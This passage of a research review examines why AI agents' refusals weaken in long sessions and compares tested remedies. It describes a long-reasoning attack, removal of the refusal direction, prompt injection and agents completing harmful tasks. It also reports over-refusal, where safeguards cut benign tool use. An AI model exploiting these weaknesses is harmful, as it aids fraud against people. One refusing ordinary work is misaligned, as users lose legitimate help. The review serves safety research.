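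Attention can spread thinly enough to cause errors. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes models' failures to find the right document among a million tokens to this spreading. Reasoning for longer may not help. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) argues that if a model's attention can't reach a piece of evidence, writing more tokens with the same attention won't recover it.

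### The refusal signal during long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues looked for a similar decline in the refusal signal itself, mainly in Qwen3-14B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Their paper also presents an attack that gets such models to reason at length about a harmless puzzle before answering a harmful request.

An initial test confirmed that the refusal direction controls this model's behavior. Removing the direction from the model's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91%, and adding it lowered compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

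Next, they gave the model prompts that contained a puzzle followed by a harmful or harmless request. The model's reasoning about the puzzle was 47,000 tokens long. The researchers cut text from the middle of it to make five shorter versions, the shortest with 1,000 tokens, and measured the projection R at the last token of each.

For harmful requests, R fell as the reasoning got longer, most strongly in the late layers. For harmless requests, it changed little. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a smaller fall between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. Zhao and colleagues call the effect refusal dilution. They shortened the reasoning by cutting only from the middle, so all versions ended with the same words, and the fall doesn't come from what the model had just written.

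The result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured R after the model had worked on the puzzle but before it had reasoned about the request. A low value could mean that the model would go on to comply, or only that it had not yet considered the request and might still recognize the harm when it did.

The direction could also have become a worse measure of refusal, since Zhao and colleagues computed it from prompts without long reasoning. The steady values for harmless requests rule out a shift that affects all requests equally. But after 47,000 tokens the model might represent harm along a somewhat different direction. Rodríguez and colleagues found such a change when they added tools. Computing a new direction at each length would test this.

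### Reasoning is not tool output

The text that Zhao and colleagues added was all the model's own reasoning rather than tool output. The request came before this text, as it does in many agent sessions, but a model may treat its own reasoning differently from a ledger or a search result. Applying the measurement to agents is therefore an extrapolation.

The content of a model's reasoning can also weaken its refusals. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared models trained on math problems with long written reasoning to models trained on the same problems and answers without the reasoning. Attacks were much more successful after training with reasoning. The models gave their own justifications for going ahead in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training with reasoning, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before either kind of training.

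This complicates another result from Zhao and colleagues. They gave 100 harmful instructions to s1-32B, a model trained to reason at length. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning down to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned as usual and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. Longer reasoning added tokens, but it also gave the model more opportunity to justify complying. The puzzle experiment avoids this problem because the added reasoning was about the puzzle, not the request.

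### Attention to the harmful words

To find out why R fell, Zhao and colleagues compared how much attention went to two parts of the original prompt:

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle

As the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the ratio of attention on the request to attention on the puzzle fell from 0.190 to 0.158. Dilution alone would leave this ratio unchanged, although the researchers see the drop as evidence of dilution. Suppose the request gets 1.9% of the attention and the puzzle gets 10%, a ratio of 0.19. If extra text cuts both shares to a quarter, they become 0.475% and 2.5%, and the ratio is still 0.19.

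The fall therefore means attention moved from the request toward the puzzle, which is unsurprising while the model is solving it. An agent summarizing tool outputs might similarly shift its attention to whatever its current step requires. That would be closer to the "safety focus displacement" that Takehi and colleagues propose than to their idea of context dilution.

The ratio fell most in layers 15 to 35. Zhao and colleagues selected the 60 attention heads in these layers whose ratios fell most consistently as the context grew. Switching off some of these heads lowered R more than switching off the same number of random heads, and heads in layers 15 to 23 had more effect than those in later layers. The heads that attend less to the request as the context grows are therefore among those that help produce the refusal signal. A stronger test would restore these heads' attention to the request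 late in a long context and check whether the model refuses again.

The researchers also mapped attention in ten successful attacks. When the model began its harmful response, most of its attention was on the reasoning and little was on the request. But reasoning made up most of the context, so the same pattern would appear even if attention were spread evenly. They also did not map any refusals for comparison.

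### The "no-hair" theorem

A request can influence later text even when later tokens don't attend to it directly. When a model reads a ledger after a request, the activations for the ledger's tokens come to contain some information about the request, and later tokens can get that information by attending to the ledger. Xiang calls this indirect route relay and analyzes how quickly a prompt's influence fades when both direct attention and relay are available.

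The method is to take two different prompts, follow them with exactly the same text, and compare the model's activations at each token of that text. Any difference must come from the prompts. If δ(t) is the size of the difference after t tokens, the theorem gives the bound

δ(t) ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

where P is the length of the longer prompt, L is the number of layers and C is a constant that depends on the network. The division by t reflects the prompt's shrinking share of attention. The logarithm reflects relay, which slows the decline but can't stop it. After enough text, the model's next word no longer depends on which prompt it read, except through what the prompt caused to appear in the text. The name comes from a theorem in physics by which a black hole keeps almost no trace of the matter that formed it.

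The proof assumes that attention uses softmax with scores that stay within fixed limits, that each layer normalizes its input before processing it, and that the activations don't come close to zero before normalization. Many current models limit the scores by design. Xiang checked the condition on activations in sequences of about 1,000 tokens but could not prove it in general. The theorem doesn't cover models that increase attention scores as the context grows, or attention heads that see only a window of recent tokens.

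The bound is also far too loose to apply to a real session. It becomes informative only when t is much larger than P multiplied by exp(Δ), where Δ is now the gap between the highest and lowest scores. With a 50-token request and a gap of 17, that product is more than a billion tokens. The theorem shows that influence must eventually fade, but experiments are needed to measure how much it fades within a usable context.

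### How fast a prompt's influence fades

Xiang measured the decline in five trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, over texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Beyond the first layers, the difference between prompts shrank approximately as t^(−α), where t is the distance from the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a tenfold increase in distance leaves a quarter of the difference. Untrained versions had a lower α, roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so training made the difference shrink faster.

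The size of the difference between the prompts hardly affected the rate. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 for two unrelated sentences and 0.69 for two sentences that differed in one word. If the same holds for harmful requests, a shocking request would start with more influence than a subtle one but lose it at about the same rate.

Putting the sentences after the prompt in random order slowed the decline in the deeper layers of trained models. Xiang suggests, but did not test, that coherent text displaces the prompt by giving the model something relevant to attend to. This could mean that meaningful tool outputs displace a request more than random padding of the same length.

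To test whether lost attention causes the decline, Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens as the context grew, by enough to offset their shrinking share of attention. In the last layer of Pythia-160m, this lowered α from 0.65 to 0.25, while the same boost to a passage just after the prompt lowered it only to 0.53. Boosting the prompt made the model 16% worse at predicting text, as measured by perplexity, and boosting the other passage made it 10% worse, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the difference in α.

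A milder boost in attention to the instruction also changed behavior. When Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens, the boost raised the share of responses entirely in French from 31% to 94%. In a larger version of the model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the context, so the improvement came from the extra attention to the instruction.

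None of these experiments tested refusals. In the measurements of α, unrelated Wikipedia passages followed the prompts, so the model had little reason to attend to the prompts. An agent deciding whether to send a fraudulent email has more reason to consult the original request. Even when a prompt loses influence on ordinary words, the model may still be able to find it when needed. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models could usually restate an instruction they had just failed to follow.

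Xiang also found that attention weights are a poor measure of influence. Sinks receive attention but carry no information about the prompt, and relay can pass on information from the prompt even when the model isn't attending to the prompt itself. Zhao and colleagues' attention ratios are therefore weaker evidence than their measurements of R, which at least track a signal known to control refusal.

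### Influence through the text itself

When Xiang let models write freely, single-word details of the prompt became undetectable in their output, but the prompt's language could still be detected. After 512 tokens, a simple classifier identified that language from the latest text with 81% to 84% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each French sentence makes the next one likely to be French, even if the model gets little information from the prompt itself.

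An agent's tool calls could carry a task forward in the same way. Suppose the letting agency's agent has looked up the banks of five tenants. Those lookups make the next step obvious, but they may not mention stealing passwords. The original request could then lose much of its influence while the agent keeps working toward the goal. This would help explain how a refusal can weaken more than the agent's ability to do the task, although Xiang's experiments did not involve agents.

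### Refusals learned in short exchanges

A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so its safety training stays intact, but a long session can present a situation that the training didn't cover. An OpenAI spokesperson described the problem differently in 2025, telling Gizmodo that in long chats "parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reviews evidence that safety training, which typically pairs a harmful request with an immediate refusal, mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes that this happens because the rest of a response is easy to predict once it has opened with an apology and a refusal, so training has little left to correct there. The model learns to refuse at the start of a response, but much less about how to stop after it has started to help.

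Nawal and colleagues note that safety training usually teaches refusal in written answers, but an agent often starts with a tool call. After that call, the agent is continuing a task, and it may have seen few examples of stopping partway through. Training designed for agents can have the same gap. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a model to judge agents' trajectories, and the judge's instructions require an agent to refuse a harmful task "straight away". Such a judge rewards early refusals but might give no credit to an agent that recognizes the harm at its fifth step and stops.

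Safety weakens late in a response at least partly because of how developers train models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much safety training lowers the probability of each token in an unsafe response. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, a staged training method increased the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0 in natural log units, making a typical token about 8,000 times less likely instead of about 27 times.

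*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) provides evidence that a model can still detect harm when it isn't refusing. As a harmful response continued, harmfulness became easier to read from the activations, but only at the formatting tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Inserting those tokens partway through a response prompted the model to refuse. The tokens contain no information about the request, so the model had been missing its usual cue to refuse. However, a series of innocent tool outputs doesn't add evidence of harm the way a continuing harmful response does.

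*LongSafety* (2024) also improved safety by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on examples of safe behavior in long contexts. Safety improved in both long and short contexts, and most quickly in the first 400 training steps. A mismatch between long contexts and the models' earlier training would explain the improvement, but the examples might also have taught the models to give harmful requests higher attention scores.

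The two explanations also overlap if, as Hadeliya and colleagues suggest, models handle very distant tokens poorly because training seldom requires them to use such tokens. An early request would then receive too little attention because of a gap in training.

### What each explanation predicts

| Arrangement | Dilution | Training mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Request-first | Refusals fall gradually as material accumulates, especially material that competes closely for attention | Refusals fall once the agent has begun to work, even if little material follows |
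| Request-last | Refusals also fall with length, unless the model favors recent text | Refusals hold, because the response comes right after the request |
| Early request repeated at the end | Refusals recover | Refusals recover |

The softmax formula doesn't depend on position, so the predicted dilution applies even when the request comes last. With equal scores, 50 tokens get 0.05% of the attention in a 100,000-token context whether they come first or last. Coming last would reduce the dilution only if the model gave more attention to recent text.

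Sun and colleagues found that agents became safer when ordinary tasks came before the request, and that the agents' hidden states moved toward those associated with safe behavior. If dilution were the only effect, the agents would have become less safe. Training mismatch explains why refusals would not weaken after these tasks, but not why they would become more common than at the start of a session, so something else about the completed tasks must have contributed.

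Shah and colleagues' test of position is also hard to explain by dilution alone. With the context length fixed, Llama-3.1-8B refused more often as the request moved toward the end. If all the text competed equally for attention, the request's position should have made no difference. A preference for recent text would fit the result, and so would training on immediate refusals.

The evidence from request-first contexts is mixed. R declines as the context gets longer, which fits dilution. The results for the small search agent that Yu, Stroebl and colleagues tested fit training mismatch somewhat better, since most of the drop in refusals came with the first document, though the agent also got a new tool at that point.

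Takehi and colleagues reason that repeating the request, or re-injection, shouldn't consistently help unless dilution is part of the cause. But repetition also puts the request right before the response, as it was when models learned to refuse, so re-injection could help by restoring a missing cue instead. If a neutral message in the same place restored most refusals, the missing cue would be the better explanation. If only the repeated request did, dilution would be.

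A long session might also weaken the harm signal while tools raise the threshold for refusing, as Rodríguez and colleagues found. A model might then comply with a request that it would have refused after either change alone. Researchers could test for this in an open-weight agent by measuring the signal and the threshold after each tool call, in sessions with short outputs and sessions with long ones. Dilution would appear as a gradual fall in the signal that depends on output length, while a change at the first call, regardless of output length, would point to training.

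## Which remedies have been tested, and at what cost?

Researchers have tried three kinds of remedy. The first repeats an early request or rule near the decision, which should help if the original loses influence as text accumulates. The second trains models differently or gives them a cue to refuse, which would be necessary if they never learned to refuse partway through a task. The third uses outside checks that examine the model's actions and leave the model unchanged.

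A remedy needs one score for how much harm it prevents and another for how much legitimate work the agent still completes, because an agent can avoid doing harm simply by no longer using its tools. A safeguard that blocked nine in ten fraudulent emails at the letting agency would be of little use if it also blocked one in three rent reminders.

### Repeating rules and requests

Gamage proposes restating an agent's prohibitions before it reaches Safe Turn Depth, the turn at which compliance falls to 50%. That would mean a reminder at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. None of the 4,416 trials included a reminder, although Gamage writes in the abstract that this restores compliance. Gamage inferred the schedule from how quickly models stopped following harmless formatting rules.

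The schedule also spaces reminders too far apart. An operator who waited until Safe Turn Depth would accept a broken rule in up to half of the responses just before each reminder. With 20 extra tools in the context, Qwen followed the bullet-point rule in only 10% of runs at turn 5, three turns after reading it, and a reminder that worked no better than the original policy file would not fix this.

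Gamage also proposes ending or resetting a session once it reaches a token budget, about 15,000 tokens for Mistral. The letting agency's agent had used 10,000 tokens by the time it drafted a single rent reminder, so such a limit would rule out much of the work people want agents to do.

The evidence is better for restoring a rule that a summary has deleted. In Chen's compaction experiment, restoring the rules cut violations from 60% of runs to zero. That doesn't show that repeating a rule helps when the original is still in the context. For harmful requests, the closest test is by Takehi and colleagues, in which repeating the user's question probably recovered about half of the refusals lost with tools.

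Bui built reminders into OpenDev, an open-source coding agent, that are triggered by events rather than a schedule. After each round of tool use, the program checks for eight situations, such as a failed tool call that the agent hasn't retried, or an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list. If it finds one, it adds a short message about it just before the model's next output. The program mentions unfinished items at most twice and a failed call at most three times. Before Bui added these limits, some reminders appeared in every round, and the agent got stuck responding to them.

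Bui reports that reminders labeled as user messages worked noticeably better than those labeled as system messages. He suggests that after 40 turns an agent barely notices another system message, while a user message seems to call for a response. The paper gives no figures for this comparison, and the reminders are about finishing work rather than refusing it. Labeling automated reminders as user messages may also make it harder for an agent to tell the user's instructions from those of other sources.

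Repeating the user's task after tool outputs is a known defense against prompt injection. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, found that it cut the success of one standard attack by 9% to 55% across four models.

Some evidence from chat models supports placing the request last. In Shah and colleagues' test with 20,000 tokens of text, Llama and Qwen refused a harmful request more often when it came at the end of the text than at the beginning. In an agent, every new tool output pushes the request further from the end, so the agent's program would have to move or repeat it at each step.

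Repeating a request at the end of the prompt costs less than moving it. Some providers can reuse their processing of the unchanged opening part of a prompt, which Bui estimates cuts the cost of that part by about 88%. Adding a copy at the end keeps all the earlier text reusable, but moving the request means everything after its old position must be processed again.

### Safety instructions in the system prompt

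Sun and colleagues added two sentences to their agents' system prompt, telling them to prioritize user safety and politely refuse requests that seem harmful. These are the average safety rates of their seven models on SODA, in percent:

| System prompt | Harmful request comes first | After 20 ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 47 | 72 |
| With safety instructions | 66 | 87 |

The instructions made every model safer at every depth, but agents were still least safe at the start. Sun and colleagues conclude that prompt wording can't close this gap, which holds for six of the models. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, the gap shrank from 14 points to almost nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, it widened from 52 to 73 points because the instructions helped much more after the first task.

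For someone deploying an agent, it matters more that the two remedies work better together than alone. The share of harmful requests that ended in harm fell from 53% with neither remedy to 13% with both. At the start of a session, the two sentences alone reduced harm about as much as five completed tasks did.

*Behavior Beyond Text* also found that the benefit of safety reminders varies by model. Of the harmful requests that Gemma 3 27B had refused in chat, 25% led to an unsafe tool call with a neutral system prompt and 3% with safety reminders. The rate fell from 37% to 11% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B, but it hardly changed for Mistral 7B.

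Sun and colleagues give no tool-use scores for their safety prompt. A test by Pan and colleagues shows that such prompts can be expensive. They used a prompt that describes common kinds of harmful request and tells the agent to refuse them. Their AgentHarm set has 176 harmful requests and 176 benign ones, so the overall accuracy A is the average of the share of harmful requests refused, R, and the share of benign requests handled correctly, B. The paper reports A and R, which is enough to work out B:

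B = 2A − R

Without the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 5.0% of harmful requests and had an overall accuracy of 52.2%, which implies that it handled 99.4% of benign requests correctly. With the prompt, it refused 30.1% of harmful requests and had an accuracy of 50.7%, which implies that it handled 71.3% of benign requests correctly. The prompt therefore raised refusals of harmful requests by 25 points but lowered correct handling of benign ones by 28 points. The other three models did better, refusing between about 5 and 35 points more of the harmful requests and losing less than 5 points on the benign ones.

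### Warming up the agent

For the warm-up they recommend, Sun and colleagues suggest 5 to 10 ordinary tasks, with the history kept in the agent's context. Averaging their results over the seven models shows why they chose that range:

| Completed tasks | Safety rate on SODA | BFCL Multi-Turn score | API-Bank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2 | 51.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | 66.5 | 53.0 | 82.9 |
| 10 | 70.3 | 50.6 | 83.2 |
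| 20 | 72.2 | 51.5 | 82.6 |

Using five tasks gives about three-quarters of the gain from using 20, and using ten gives more than nine-tenths. Tool-use scores barely change on average, though Gemma4-26B lost 5 points on BFCL Multi-Turn after ten tasks.

A warm-up has other drawbacks. At the earlier estimate of about 470 tokens per simple task, ten tasks would add about 4,700 tokens to every session. Someone also has to write suitable tasks and provide a safe environment to run them in. Sun and colleagues matched the tasks to each benchmark's setting, so it isn't clear that one generic set would work for every agent.

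A suggested alternative that takes less compute is to insert the task requests without any responses from the agent. This is riskier than the suggestion implies. Qwen3-4B's score on API-Bank fell 12 points after 20 requests, and on AgentHarm, Qwen3.5-9B was less safe than with no history.

A warm-up also changes only what comes before the harmful request. The SODA tasks are short, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit would last through a long series of tool outputs after the request, or if the user kept asking.

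### Showing the agent examples of refusal

Sun and colleagues also filled the history with harmful requests, each followed by a brief refusal. After 20 such examples, safety rates on SODA reached 90% to 99%, compared with 58% to 92% after ordinary tasks.

The results were less stable on AgentHarm:

| Model | No history | After 20 ordinary tasks | After 20 refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 78 | 94 |
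| Llama-3.3-70B | 27 | 74 | 92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61 | 81 | 73 |
| Qwen3-30B | 63 | 85 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 74 | 82 |
| Gemma4-4B | 73 | 81 | 64 |
| Gemma4-26B | 76 | 88 | 81 |

Qwen3-30B became much less safe after seeing 20 example refusals. Sun and colleagues think the examples confused the model because they were unlike anything it would have written. The seven models' average safety rate was 73% after the refusals, compared with 80% after ordinary tasks.

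The examples also made most models refuse more legitimate work. Both Llama models refused almost no ordinary tasks without the examples, but 13% to 15% with them. Gemma4-4B's refusal rate on these tasks rose from 16% to 21%. Tool-use scores fell by an average of 4.3 points on BFCL Multi-Turn and 2.4 on API-Bank, where Llama-3.1-8B lost 20 points.

### Fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues tested whether training could do better by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on AgentAlign, which has 18,749 examples combining refusals of harmful agent tasks with successful tool use on benign ones. The model's safety rate on first requests rose from 44% to 91% on SODA and from 61% to 100% on AgentHarm, but its score fell from 64% to 17% on BFCL Multi-Turn and from 86% to 65% on API-Bank. Some of the safety gain came from the model largely stopping its use of tools.

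AgentAlign had reported little loss of ability. According to Sun and colleagues, that loss was measured on AgentHarm's benign tasks, which are easier than the multi-step tasks in BFCL Multi-Turn. The measured loss from a safeguard can therefore be very small on one test of useful work and severe on another.

Fine-tuning also reversed the cold-start gap. The trained model was safest on the first request, and its safety then fell to 82% after five tasks and recovered to 86% after 20. These results come from a single training run on one small model, so they don't show that safety training must damage tool use. A gentler run, or training data with harder tool-use examples, might have kept more of the model's ability. Sun and colleagues didn't train on long sessions either. *LongSafety* did train on long contexts and improved safety in them, but it tested chat models rather than agents.

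### Steering the model's activations

If a model's weights are open, developers can add some amount of the refusal direction to its activations as it runs. *Behavior Beyond Text* tested this on five models. In Qwen3-14B, the largest amount that still produced coherent text cut unsafe tool calls from 54% to 24% of harmful requests, but it also cut tool use on benign requests from 66% to 48%. A larger amount eliminated nearly all unsafe calls but turned half of the model's outputs into gibberish.

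The tradeoff between safety and usefulness was worse at stronger settings. In Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-70B, removing nearly all unsafe tool calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones. Gentler settings sometimes worked well. One lowered Mistral's unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without changing its benign tool use. Command R's unsafe calls fell from 12% to 4%, but its refusals of benign requests rose from 3% to 18%.

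Steering seems to affect whether a model acts more than how carefully it chooses its actions. As long as a steered model still called tools on more than a tenth of prompts, over half of its calls on harmful requests remained unsafe. The steering direction also doesn't simply control refusal, since removing it from Qwen3-14B in chat raised the refusal rate from 78% to 94% instead of lowering it as expected.

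Pan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by shifting its activations in the opposite direction to the change that tool schemas cause. At a moderate strength, refusals of harmful requests rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. The remaining 7.5% of outputs were unusable. At twice that strength, 77.5% of outputs were unusable and refusals fell to 20%. The experiment used only harmful requests, so the effect of steering on useful work is unknown.

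Xiang kept a small model answering in French by mildly boosting its attention to the instruction to do so. This method strengthens an instruction instead of a refusal signal. It made the model slightly worse at predicting text and caused it to echo the instruction in its responses. Xiang did not test refusals, and boosting attention to an early harmful request might help a model recognize the harm but might also help it carry out the request.

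### Supplying the start of the response

A simpler way to influence a model is to write the first few words of its response, which fits the evidence that safety training mostly affects how responses begin. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on models that had become less safe after training on ordinary agent tasks. For example, training Llama-3.1-8B to navigate websites raised its success on benign web tasks from 2% to 22%, but also raised its completion of harmful ones from 24% to 62%.

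When Hahm and colleagues made the trained Llama agents begin every response with "I can't", the web agent refused all the harmful tasks, but its success on benign web tasks fell from 22% to 10%. A coding agent still refused only 11% of harmful tasks, and its success on benign ones fell from 84% to 47%.

They then searched for better openings with a method called PING. In each of 20 rounds, GPT-4o proposed five openings. The researchers tried each one on a small set of tasks and gave it the score

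overall score = share of benign tasks completed + share of harmful tasks refused

The best openings served as examples for later rounds, and the agent then used the highest-scoring opening from all rounds as its prefix. Refusals of harmful tasks rose by an average of 68 percentage points for web agents and 45 for coding agents, while success on benign tasks fell by less than 2 points for both. The Llama coding agent still refused only 36% of harmful tasks.

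The position of the added text mattered here too. Llama's web agent refused 79% of harmful tasks when its response began with optimized text, but only 14% when text optimized in the same way was added to the end of the user's message. Adding text to the user's message still worked for closed models, where Hahm and colleagues couldn't write the start of the response. It raised the refusal rate of a Gemini 2.0 Flash coding agent by 66 percentage points.

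The side effects may not be as small in other kinds of work. For the web agents, the researchers chose the prefix using seven harmful and seven benign tasks from their own benchmark, then measured refusals on the benchmark's other 63 harmful tasks. They also didn't add long material to the context. Length should weaken a prefix less than an instruction at the start, because the prefix always sits right where the agent decides, but that is a prediction.

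### Judging the request separately

Pan and colleagues built a defense called SafeKeep based on their finding that tool schemas weaken the refusal signal. Before the agent acts, its model receives the request with the tool descriptions rewritten as plain text, and answers only whether carrying out the request would be unsafe. If the model answers no, the request goes to the normal agent with its usual schemas. If it answers yes, SafeKeep blocks the tools and supplies the opening words of a refusal for the model to complete.

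Pan and colleagues compared SafeKeep with three other safeguards on AgentHarm. One was the safety prompt that had cost Llama so many benign tasks. Another was the same two-stage check with the schemas left in place. The third, SafeHarbor, retrieves safety rules relevant to each request. These are averages over two open models and two closed ones, with the benign figures calculated as B = 2A − R:

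| Safeguard | Harmful requests refused | Benign requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 98% |
| Safety prompt | 42% | 90% |
| Separate check, schemas kept | 45% | 85% |
| SafeHarbor | 47% | 96% |
| SafeKeep | 71% | 89% |

Pan and colleagues emphasize that SafeKeep had the highest overall accuracy with every model, but it also lost about 9 points on benign requests. An operator who receives a thousand ordinary requests for each harmful one might prefer SafeHarbor, which stopped fewer harmful requests but lost less than 2 points.

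The plain-text descriptions made the largest difference for Llama, which refused 72% of harmful requests with them and 6% when the check kept the schemas. With GPT-5.4 mini, the version with schemas refused more harmful requests than SafeKeep (66% compared with 57%) but handled fewer benign ones correctly (57% compared with 87%).

The figures for benign tasks probably count attempted tasks rather than completed ones, because Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to complete 99% of them. But SafeKeep doesn't change the agent that does the work, so it should avoid the kind of collapse that fine-tuning caused. It also requires an extra model call, and Pan and colleagues did not measure the resulting delay.

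SafeKeep also reduced the average success rate of prompt injections from 25.6% to 2.5% on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attack cases. GPT-5.4 mini resisted all of them even without SafeKeep.

The design could suit long sessions, though Pan and colleagues tested it only in short contexts. A separate check could assess the request without the accumulated tool outputs, so they wouldn't dilute it. But the check would then miss any harm that is clear only from earlier steps.

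### Checks outside the model

A guardrail can also be a different model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Hahm and colleagues tested two, LlamaGuard3 and WildGuard, with their coding agents:

| Agent and measure, in percent | PING | WildGuard | LlamaGuard3 | PING and WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful tasks refused | 36 | 12 | 12 | 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, benign tasks completed | 69 | 72 | 71 | 69 |
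| Gemini 2.0 Flash, harmful tasks refused | 70 | 27 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, benign tasks completed | 79 | 84 | 79 | 79 |

The guardrails caught few harmful tasks on their own, but PING and WildGuard together caught more than PING alone and blocked no additional benign tasks. The comparison favors PING because Hahm and colleagues tuned only PING for these tasks.

Other checks examine each action before it happens. One, called Task Shield, blocks any proposed tool call that doesn't serve the user's task. Lee and colleagues found that it cut the success of the same standard injection attack by at least 70% in all four models, more than repeating the task did. It has to run before every tool call, and it offers little protection when the user has the harmful aim, because sending a fraudulent email serves the task if the letting agency's manager asked for it.

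The effect of fixed rules in program code doesn't depend on how much text a model has read, unlike that of the model-based remedies. OpenDev can use such rules to leave tools out of an agent's list, require a person's approval, and block commands that match known dangerous patterns. Bui describes these rules but doesn't measure how much harm they prevent or how often they interrupt legitimate work.

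*Behavior Beyond Text* gives a rough idea of the second cost. Its researchers wrote 20 rules that flag a tool call if, for instance, it lacks a required approval or sends a message to an unapproved recipient outside the organization. They used the rules to score agents, not to stop them. Depending on the model, the rules would have flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs with tools. Because the researchers wrote the rules for their own simulated tools and checked them against these same runs, an organization with messier data should expect more false alarms.

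A stricter rule would limit where the values in a tool call may come from. The letting agency could require that every recipient's address come from the manager's message or the agency's contact list, never from an email the agent has read. An instruction planted in an email then couldn't make the agent send the tenants' details to a stranger, however long the session had run. But the agent also couldn't reply to a new tenant whose address appeared only in an incoming email unless the manager approved it. The rule also wouldn't prevent the disclosure if the manager supplied the fraudulent address.

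### Where the remedies have been tested

Few of these remedies have been tested on harmful requests in long agent sessions. Sun and colleagues came closest when they tested warm-up, safety instructions and refusal examples, but their sessions were probably much shorter than the contexts in which Hadeliya and colleagues saw the largest changes in refusal.

| Remedy | What researchers tested it on | Gain | Loss or cost |
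|---|---|---|---|
| Restating rules before Safe Turn Depth | Proposal only, based on harmless formatting rules | Unknown | A few extra tokens per reminder |
| Event-based reminders | Long coding sessions, unfinished work | Better task completion, no figures | Agent can get stuck on reminders without limits |
| Repeating the user's question | Harmful image requests after tool outputs | Probably half of the lost refusals | An extra response for each request that used tools |
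| Repeating the user's task | Prompt injections in short sessions | 9% to 55% fewer successful attacks | Extra tokens after each tool output |
| Placing the request last | Harmful requests, mostly in chat, with 20,000 tokens | More refusals in two small models | The program must move or repeat the request |
| Safety instructions | Harmful requests after 0 to 20 tasks | Safety up 19 points at the start and 14 after 20 tasks | Up to 28 points of benign work in another test |
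| Warm-up of 5 to 10 tasks | Harmful requests after completed tasks | Safety up 19 to 23 points | Little average change in tool use, longer context |
| Refusal examples | Harmful requests after 0 to 20 examples | 90% to 99% safe on SODA, unstable on AgentHarm | Up to 15 points more refusals of ordinary tasks |
| Safety fine-tuning | Harmful requests after 0 to 20 tasks, one model | Safety from 44% to 91% on first requests | BFCL Multi-Turn from 64% to 17% |
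| Steering along the refusal direction | Harmful requests in short contexts | Unsafe calls from 54% to 24% in Qwen3-14B | Benign tool use from 66% to 48% |
| Boosting attention to the instruction | Harmless instructions | More consistent compliance | Slightly worse text prediction, echoed instructions |
| Optimized response openings | Harmful web and coding tasks without added context | Refusals up 45 to 68 points | Less than 2 points of benign success |
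| SafeKeep | Harmful requests and injections in short contexts | Refusals from 24% to 71% | About 9 points on benign requests, an extra model call |
| Checking each call against the task | Prompt injections in short sessions | At least 70% fewer successful attacks | A check before every tool call |
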